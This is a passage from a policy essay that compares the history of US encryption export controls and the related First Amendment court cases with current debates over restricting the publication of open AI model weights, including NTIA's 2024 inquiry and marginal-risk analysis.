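The government could not keep the ideas secret, so it concentrated on encryption products, and above all on the length of their keys. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one until the message makes sense, so each added bit also doubles the work.

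A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion. The 16 additional bits multiply the search by

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536.$$

In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate used a single graphics computer, priced at $83,000, to test more than 830,000 keys a second. It found a 40-bit key in 8 days and would have needed 15 days to try every possible 40-bit key. The same machine would have taken about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. But computers were doubling in speed roughly every 18 months, and each doubling offsets one extra bit of key length. At that rate, a single computer could try every 56-bit key in about 15 days after 24 years, even if nobody built a machine specially for the job.

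The 56-bit figure came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and recommended to businesses. IBM designed it, originally with a 128-bit key, and NSA suggested changes. Critics suspected the agency of leaving itself a way in. The shorter key made DES weaker, but some of NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about.

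Encryption was on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, and NSA advised on licences. The department could refuse a licence on general national-security grounds, take as long as it liked to decide, and disregard whether similar products were available abroad. No court could review its decision. Companies preferred the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, because Commerce had 120 days to decide, the law required it to consider availability abroad, and exporters could appeal to a judge.

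From 1992, software companies could move a mass-market product to the Commerce list if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for that limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Officials let banks use encryption of any strength for financial transactions. But they went beyond the written rules by also treating programs as munitions if they contained no encryption but had a socket where a customer could plug some in.

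The 40-bit keys allowed for export soon proved weak. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke the export-grade encryption on a test order sent to the online shop of Netscape, the leading browser company. His search for the key took 8 days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and another team had found it two hours earlier. Doligez noted that many people had access to that much computing power. Netscape estimated that breaking one session would cost at least $10,000 in computer time, but the maker of a machine that an MIT student used to break the same encryption later put the cost at $584.

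### PGP and the Clipper chip

By then strong encryption was circulating for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which combined public-key cryptography with conventional encryption so that ordinary people could protect their email. Copies spread over the internet and reached other countries almost immediately. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies already in circulation. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

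Officials were more lenient with a printed program than with the same program on a disk. The engineer Philip Karn challenged this distinction in court, and PGP's supporters exploited it. In 1997 they carried printed books out of the United States containing a new version's source code, the text that programmers write and can read. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and assembled a working program, which took a lot of tedious work but very little money.

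The government, meanwhile, had tried to offer strong encryption that it could still read. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials feared that such devices would become common and make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA method with an 80-bit key. That is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so trying every possible key would take almost 17 million times as long. But under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen.

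Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption and defeat the escrow by feeding the chip false data in place of the information officials needed to find the key. AT&T put Clipper in its telephone device, but few people outside the government wanted it.

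A ban on other encryption would not have made key escrow work. The National Research Council noted that people could encrypt a message with their own software before passing it through an escrowed device, and that it can be hard even to prove that a file is encrypted. It recommended that no law restrict any form of encryption inside the United States, which was also the Clinton administration's position. The government therefore promoted escrow mainly through export law. In 1995 officials proposed easing export controls on encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that suitable bodies held copies of the keys.

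### The study of 1996

Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the National Research Council's 16-member committee. The 13 members with security clearances concluded that the secret details were not essential to the policy debate. This mattered because officials often tell critics that they would think differently if they could see the secret evidence.

The National Research Council committee found that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption to a degree it called "nontrivial". American companies accounted for over half of the world's sales of information technology, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. A study by the Commerce Department and NSA, published the same year, found none that did. Free encryption programs were easy to download, and the committee guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill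 to do it. But most people used whatever came with their software, and companies wanted products that an established supplier would support.

The same committee saw why this could not last. Controls could limit the spread of products but not of the knowledge behind them, and the major powers already made their own encryption, which was practically unbreakable. The controls also couldn't account for all the unencrypted traffic abroad, because most Americans didn't bother with encryption either.

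The committee also found that export rules had weakened encryption at home, where no law limited it. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product cost them money. Netscape offered a boxed browser with strong encryption and a downloadable one with 40-bit encryption. Most of its American customers chose the download because it was more convenient. In China, thieves apparently copied files from a customer-support office that served a major multinational. File encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

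The committee recommended that the government gradually relax the controls but not abolish them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily if they gave the government their products' full technical details. It thought DES would be good enough for most commercial purposes for another decade. If American companies could sell only 40-bit products, foreign customers might turn to suppliers with stronger encryption that NSA understood less well. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

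At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration transferred export control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could now export 56-bit products, but only for two years, and only if they submitted a plan for building products with key recovery, a later name for much the same idea as escrow. President Clinton's order also denied exporters a benefit they might have expected from the move. It exempted encryption from the rule that Commerce must consider whether comparable products are available abroad, on the ground that exports could harm national security even when they were.

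### Breaking DES and counting foreign products

Officials went on defending 56-bit keys. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, denied in June 1998 that the FBI could break DES. Five weeks later EFF announced that it had built a machine that could, using custom chips and an ordinary personal computer, for less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in less than 13 seconds. It found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, somewhat early in the search, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken nine or ten days.

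The following January the machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers over the internet, broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF (1999). The National Research Council had expected DES to stay secure for a decade, but EFF, a small nonprofit organisation, had broken it after two years. EFF published the machine's design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules.

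If buyers could no longer trust 56-bit products, the foreign alternatives mattered more. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods that allowed longer keys than DES. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. The researchers judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. They also found advertisements in which foreign companies warned that American encryption came with red tape and might be weak.

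The survey has limits as evidence. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, and they did not measure how many people used them. Three years earlier, a National Research Council committee had read brochures and manuals for products in a previous edition of the survey and found some alarming designs, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were any better.

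Brokat, a German company, is better evidence than the total of 805 because it shows customers switching. In the 1990s German banks could not get strong encryption in American browsers, and Brokat offered it to them. By 1998, four years after its founding, the company had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The American rules had given Brokat an opportunity to sell everything else it offered, according to a presidential advisory group whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprint.

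Exporters wanted Congress to make foreign availability the legal test. A 1999 Senate bill would have allowed immediate export of strong encryption wherever foreign products offered the same strength. The Commerce Committee approved it, but the bill went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That September, the administration announced that it would relax the controls itself. It is hard to say how much the survey contributed, since DES had been broken, industry was lobbying hard and an appeals court had just sided with Daniel Bernstein, an academic who wanted to publish encryption code. Officials were clearly thinking about foreign competition, though. In the text of the new rule, they promised to respond if the European Union put American exporters at a disadvantage by letting encryption move freely among its members.

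### The rule of January 2000

The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. American companies could now sell encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers in most of the world, usually after a technical review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. The embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea remained. The Bureau of Export Administration published the rule in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which presents the review as a way to classify products, not to delay or block sales.

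The rule restricted published source code least. Programmers could post their code on the internet without a review or a licence if they gave it away and did not require royalties on products that others built from it. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy by the time of publication. People who downloaded and used the code did not have to report anything. The government did not treat a public posting in itself as a knowing export to an embargoed country, even though anyone there could download the file.

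Under this arrangement a publisher notifies the government but does not ask for permission, so the publisher does not need to know the recipients in advance. In 2011 the government removed most publicly available ready-to-run encryption programs from the regulations altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) gives the reason that anyone can download such software once it is public.

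### The weaknesses that remained

The controls continued to cause harm after they ended. In the 1990s, engineers included weak, export-grade encryption among the options that two computers can choose from when they start a secure connection, so that browsers and websites could communicate even if one of them had nothing stronger. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many programs still contained them.

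In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a user and a website could trick them into using an export-grade key, even though both supported much stronger ones. The old rules had limited RSA keys in exported products to 512 bits. Such a key is far weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015, breaking one took a little over seven hours and about $100 of rented computing power, according to Softpedia's *Strong SSL TLS Ciphers Downgraded to Use Weak Crypto Key*. The websites of the NSA and the FBI were among those at risk. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that the researchers had found over a third of websites with trusted security certificates to be vulnerable.

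Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, a related flaw in how computers agree on a key using Diffie and Hellman's method. It initially affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains. Software companies fixed both problems quickly, but it is unknown how much criminals had exploited them beforehand. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2015), treated FREAK as a lesson in how deliberate weaknesses in encryption have effects their designers don't intend. The government had wanted foreigners to have weaker encryption than Americans, but the weaknesses still exposed Americans fifteen years after it abandoned that policy.

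### What the delay bought, and for whom

The government wanted to delay the spread of encryption and had never expected to stop it for good. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they expected to read less and less foreign traffic in the long run, whatever the rules. The controls had some success as a delay, since a significant part of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted in the mid-1990s. Licensing also gave NSA a detailed view of American products before they went on sale, and some influence over their design. The intelligence gained from the controls remains largely secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against lost sales and weaker security. Still, the evidence does not support the claim that the controls locked nothing down, which Corgea attributes approvingly to the security community of the time.

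Such a delay would be less useful against some of the dangers of open weights. An eavesdropping agency benefits from every target who doesn't bother to encrypt, so a control that keeps most people from encrypting gives the agency much of what it wants. But a control that stopped most people and missed the determined ones would do little against the lone attackers Hinton fears. The delay could help only if others used the time to build defences.

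Open weights may also prove more harmful than encryption did, because a capable model can help its user attack other people as well as defend against them. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals and spies benefit too, and investigators lose evidence, but an encryption program cannot break into a hospital's computers. Wrongly allowing the release of weights could lead to deaths, whereas the government risked losing intelligence when it relaxed its encryption rules in 2000.

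However, the controls on encryption were harmful because encryption is useful for defense, and part of that argument applies to models. Restrictions on open weights would leave defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese model after its break-in, with fewer tools. The restrictions probably would not produce another vulnerability like FREAK, since a weaker model on one company's computers does not by itself make everyone else's less secure.

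Weights are much harder to recreate than encryption. Two academics at Stanford matched a secret British discovery with little more than mathematics, and volunteers rebuilt PGP from printed pages. A rival who reads a good paper about a frontier model still needs the chips, the data and hundreds of millions of dollars. Weights are therefore easier to control than encryption was, but only until they are published.

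Controls on models face fewer potential foreign suppliers than controls on encryption did, because only a few companies anywhere can train a model near the frontier, whereas 35 countries were selling encryption by 1999. But a foreign developer that publishes strong weights supplies everyone at once, as Chinese companies did in 2026. Foreign encryption sellers had to win customers and support them, which is partly why American controls had an effect for so long. Inconvenience kept most people from using free encryption in the 1990s, but it is a weaker barrier for models because other companies can run the published weights and rent out access.

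## Court cases on publishing dangerous information

Since 1979 the American government has fought one well-known lawsuit over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb and three over encryption programs. In each, the people who wanted to publish relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Both sides in the argument over open weights cite these cases, often overstating what they settled. None produced a lasting appeals-court ruling on whether the government could lawfully forbid the publication.

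### Prior restraint

A government can punish people after they publish something, or it can stop them beforehand with a court order or a licensing rule, which lawyers call a prior restraint. England made printers get official licences until 1695, and American courts distrust anything similar. A prosecutor who brings charges after publication has to persuade a jury, and the public can read the text and judge the charges. If officials block publication, few people can tell whether those officials were protecting the country or themselves. Writers who need an official's permission also tend to censor themselves.

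The Supreme Court has never outright banned prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) it struck down a state law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, but said that in wartime the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships. In 1971 the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but later courts have often used his words as the test.

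### The hydrogen-bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print his account to show that nuclear secrecy was futile. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it is created ("born classified"), and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

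In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He found that the magazine's article explained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that no public source had described correctly. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He also thought people could debate nuclear secrecy without the technical details. The case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers because those documents were mostly history and because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, specifically prohibited disclosing the bomb information.

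Warren relied heavily on the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo the nuclear war that might result if he wrongly let it publish. People make much the same argument about weights, which a developer cannot take back once they are published. The argument is weak because it depends on how bad the harm would be but not on how likely it is, so it could justify suppressing almost anything with a remote chance of causing a catastrophe. Warren found only that the article "could" speed up a foreign weapons programme, which is much weaker than Stewart's "surely".

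Before issuing the order, Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, but the magazine refused. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a settlement, warning that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. The order covered more than the article. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), a radio network, that he could not confirm or deny what others had published. When a Milwaukee newspaper sent a reporter to look for the secret in public libraries, Knoll could not comment on what the reporter found.

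That September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter to a senator from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied bomb designs as a hobby. The letter described much the same ideas as Morland's article, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

The appeals court therefore never decided whether Warren was right, or whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing secrets that he worked out for himself. A trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts. The order was useful only until someone else published the same information, which one determined hobbyist was able to do for a bomb design. Weights are much harder to recreate, so a court order against publishing them might stay useful for longer.

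### Code on paper and on disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, the engineer who challenged the export rules on encryption, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book that includes printed source code for several encryption methods. The department said he didn't. A week later he asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classed it as a munition.

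Karn sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He applied a fairly lenient test because officials objected to the disk's ability to help foreigners hide their messages, not to any idea it expressed, and the rule passed. Karn argued that the same code was already available abroad, but Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy. He also thought it reasonable to treat the book and the disk differently, because typing in or scanning the printed code took extra work.

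The case went back to the trial court in 1997, after the government had moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and no appeals court ruled on Karn's free-speech claim. If other judges followed Richey, the government could restrict weights fairly easily, because it would again be objecting to what the material can do. Printing was a way around the rules for PGP, but it would not work for Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

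### Bernstein's withdrawn victory

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court for a while. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a point about the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into an output of fixed length and have many other uses. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish the source code, a plain-English version of it and, at first, his academic paper about it.

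Bernstein sued in February 1995. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules. The government appealed.

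In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's decision by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that source code, unlike an equation, can control a computer. Fletcher pointed out that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows. In any case, she wrote, speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function.

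The licensing system failed mainly because of its procedures. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal. In a 1965 film censorship case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court had required censors to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge, and go to court themselves to justify a ban. The encryption rules violated at least the first two requirements.

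Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel gave no opinion on object code. It also did not decide whether Snuffle was dangerous enough to justify a ban, because the government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to exchange ideas, but thought most people want encryption code to encrypt things, so he considered it more like a tool than speech.

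The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, leaving it without legal force (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and the following year Patel dismissed the case because nobody was threatening Bernstein. Bernstein pointed out in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) that Patel never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

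People nevertheless often say that *Bernstein* established that code is speech. EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a summary by the organisation that backed the lawsuit, says that the Ninth Circuit ruled that source code was protected speech. The panel did, but a withdrawn opinion cannot settle the question, and this one covered only source code as cryptographers use it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, offers a more modest version, which is that something can be code and still be speech. (He also writes that the government settled with Bernstein, but the case ended with Patel's dismissal.)

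### Junger and what followed

*Junger v. Daley* is the better precedent, because the opinion still stands. Peter Junger, who taught a course in Ohio on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that export controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. He challenged the rules and lost in the trial court.

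In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that decision. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. A court considers what the code does at the next stage, when it decides how far the government may restrict it. The government must then show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". The judges did not apply this test to the encryption rules, which the government had just relaxed. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

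People who want to publish code have not always won by arguing that it is speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let a company post files for 3D-printed guns while its lawsuit continued. The majority reasoned that anything the company posted in the meantime would stay online permanently, whatever the court decided later. This is Warren's argument about irreversible mistakes on a much smaller scale, and it would apply easily to model weights.

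### Are weights speech?

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a comment to the Commerce Department that relied on the source-code cases and warned that export controls on weights might unlawfully restrict scientific discussion. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing and using open models. The comparison with source code has some force because researchers share weights so that others can test their results and study how a model works, much as Bernstein wanted to share Snuffle.

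Rozenshtein thinks the comparison between weights and source code fails because people read source code but not weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language Python can follow the code for a small model, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at the list of numbers that training produces. Leading researchers needed months to begin working out how one medium-sized model works. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes the numbers either.

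Weights contain information about the model, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make them speech. He uses an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but the padlock still isn't speech. Rozenshtein also considers whether weights might count as scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are just as hard to read. He replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything.

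This last reply is weaker than the point about reading, because it depends on what most people use code for, as Judge Nelson's argument did in dissent. The Sixth Circuit found that code's function could justify more regulation, but still treated code as protected speech. However, both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and weights are more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling. On the existing cases, Rozenshtein probably has the better argument, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

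Another argument for protection is based on models' outputs. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a company makes editorial choices in selecting training data and deciding how its model should behave, and that the public has a right to receive the results. Paradis (2024) also treats language models as speech and would apply the strictest test to restrictions on them. Salib (2024) argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, although tools that help people speak deserve lesser protection.

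Even if outputs are speech, the government might still be able to restrict weights. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not justify banning a video game by pointing out that nobody reads its object code. But he notes that most people use AI models through a company's servers and never need the weights. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to chat with a model, but it is less convincing for someone who wants outputs that the companies don't allow.

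### What a ban would have to survive

The answer matters because it affects how much the government has to prove. American courts examine some restrictions much more strictly than others.

| Situation | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection between the ban and a legitimate aim |
| Weights are speech, but the ban targets what they do | Intermediate | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, a real harm that the ban would reduce, and no more restriction of speech than necessary |
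| The ban targets what the weights communicate | Strict | A compelling aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
| The government blocks publication in advance for national security | Stewart's test for prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage that would surely follow |

A ban would almost certainly survive rational basis review. Under intermediate scrutiny, the outcome would probably depend on whether comparable models are available abroad. Judge Richey declined to consider this, but under the Sixth Circuit's test the government would have to explain how a ban reduces a harm when people can download equally capable weights from China. The government would have a much stronger case for banning release of the first model to reach some dangerous level of ability.

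The type of danger could also matter. The government can argue that a ban aimed at hacking regulates a tool, because the model itself breaks into the computer. If a model explains how to grow a virus, the harm comes from the information it gives the user. Courts might therefore apply strict scrutiny to a ban aimed at biological attacks, which worry Hinton and Amodei at least as much as hacking does. The government can still win under a demanding test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, but that law left people free to publish what they liked on their own.

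Stewart's test would be the hardest to meet. Someone who downloads a model might need months to do serious harm with it, or might never try. But Warren called the danger from Morland's article immediate although any new hydrogen bomb was years away, and a judge who reads the word that loosely could ban publishing weights too. Congress might avoid this test by making publication a crime and prosecuting afterwards. Such a law would still have to meet one of the other three tests, and a conviction would not undo the release, but the threat of conviction might deter a large company.

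Any law against publishing models would be challenged in court, as McGuire's warning about free speech implies, but these cases don't show that courts would strike it down.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes a way to regulate them without waiting for an answer. He argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way, so that it has a better chance of surviving if a court later decides that weights are speech.

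The faults in the encryption rules suggest what those protections would involve. Officials would need specific grounds for refusing a licence, such as a model's results on a particular test, rather than just a general appeal to national security. They would have to decide by a fixed date, and a developer could quickly take a refusal to a judge, who would expect the government to prove its case. If officials missed the deadline and the developer could then publish, they could lose control of a dangerous model before anyone had finished testing it, but making the developer keep waiting would repeat the fault in the encryption rules. Even with good procedures, a court would still ask whether the reason for a refusal was strong enough.

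All of this applies only to American governments. European human-rights law also protects expression, but expressly lets governments restrict it for national security when the restriction is necessary and has a basis in law. Chinese courts would not be a comparable obstacle if the Chinese government decided to stop its companies from publishing weights. The US government may therefore find it harder than the Chinese government to restrict its developers, and a developer that wins in an American court gains no right to publish in other countries.

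The First Amendment could still matter for foreign weights once they reach the United States. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold's argument depends on the same right to receive information, and an American who wanted to download a banned Chinese model could make that argument in court.

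## The American inquiry of 2024 and the export rule of 2025

The courts have not settled whether the American government may forbid people to publish model weights. Officials considered a ban in 2024 and again in 2025, and decided against it both times. A Commerce Department report in July 2024 recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them. In January 2025 an export rule required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted all published weights. Some critics called that exemption a paradox.

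In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with "widely available" weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. It published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The order covered only large models, so the agency set its threshold at 10 billion weights, but it warned that a model's size is an unreliable guide to its abilities.

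### The case for publishing weights

Much of the case for open weights concerns competition. An advanced model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. NTIA compared models in this respect to books and television shows, and noted that a few sellers tend to dominate such markets. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, whereas the proposed budget for a national computing facility for researchers was $2.6 billion over six years. A start-up that builds on downloaded weights avoids the cost of training, and no supplier can cut it off for becoming a competitor.

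The agency was cautious about how much published weights would increase competition. Published weights do not give anyone the chips to train the next model, so they probably help companies that build products on top of models more than they increase competition among the few that train them. A large company might even strengthen its position by giving a model away, because outsiders would then build on its technology and improve it for free.

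Privacy is a simpler argument for publishing weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. It can also adapt the model to its own work, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Small communities can adapt models to languages and needs that large AI companies find unprofitable to serve.

Open weights also help researchers and auditors. Meta's Llama 2 let outsiders study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique introduced by OpenAI that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing of a model, though a thorough audit also needs the data and code. People who find a problem can sometimes fix it for their own purposes. For example, the maker of a therapy chatbot can filter out dangerous mental-health advice more precisely than a general-purpose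 developer, who has to anticipate every use.

Supporters also worry that if a few companies hold all the good models, those companies will decide who may use AI and for what, and a flaw in one model can affect thousands of products at once. Open weights let more people make those decisions. The agency also saw a diplomatic benefit, since countries that can freely use American models have less reason to adopt Chinese ones.

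### The case against

The main objections to publishing weights are that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot watch what they do or take the weights back. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which passes a file directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

The best-documented harm from open models in 2024 was sexual imagery of children, and of adults who had not consented. Someone with a small set of photographs of a person can fine-tune an open image model to produce any number of realistic fakes of them. The provider of a closed model can block such requests, though not reliably. The fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. The open models that people used for this had fewer than 10 billion weights, so a restriction on the large models in Biden's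 order would not have applied to them.

Open weights can also help rival governments. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow its development of AI. A Chinese laboratory that downloads American weights benefits from training done on chips it cannot legally buy, and can spend the money it saves on adapting the model for military use. This was a serious argument in 2024, when many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. It was much weaker by July 2026, when the strongest open-weight model was Chinese.

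OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model was closed. The agency pointed out that these hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available. Presumably they wanted the better product, so as open models improve, attackers have less reason to accept the risk of being watched.

### Marginal risk

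Criminals wrote fraudulent emails and broke into computers before language models existed, so deciding whether a release is too dangerous requires knowing how much risk it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to assess this. An analyst describes a threat, estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. They judged that open models had considerably worsened the problem of sexual images made without consent, but found much less evidence that they added risk in the automated search for software flaws.

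NTIA adopted the idea and asked what risk open weights add beyond closed models, what risk they add beyond other technology such as search engines, and what risk a future release would add beyond the weights already in circulation.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that can answer questions about growing dangerous viruses. Suppose also that, of every 1,000 untrained people who try to make one, 10 would succeed with a search engine and textbooks, 12 with a closed model whose filters they sometimes get past, and 13 with the best model already available for download. If 15 would succeed with the new model, the marginal risk of publishing it is 2 in 1,000, because 13 could have succeeded anyway.

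These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. In 2024 NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than information on the internet did. If so, all four numbers in the example would be roughly equal. NTIA added that a lack of information might not be the main obstacle. But it was assessing the models of mid-2024, and it warned that models with better reasoning or specialised training data could be different.

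Critics object that each release raises the baseline for the next. Once the company publishes its model, the baseline becomes 15 successes, and a second company can publish a model that raises the number to 17, again adding only 2. After ten such releases the number has risen from 13 to 33, although no single release looked alarming. Companies also have an incentive to point to each other's models. When OpenAI assessed the risks of releasing its open model in 2025, it compared the model with existing open models. NTIA anticipated the problem and said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

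The critics are right about a series of releases, but marginal risk is still the correct measure of what blocking one release would achieve. If people can already download an equivalent, a ban prevents very little. A government could judge each release against what is already available and also limit the total risk added since a fixed date. The limit would be useful only if officials acted before the release that would cross it.

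The answer also depends on the attacker. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an article from early 2025, points out that a government such as China's may already have powerful closed models, so an open one adds little to what it can do. A small criminal or terrorist group may have no other model as good.

### Sharing a model without publishing it

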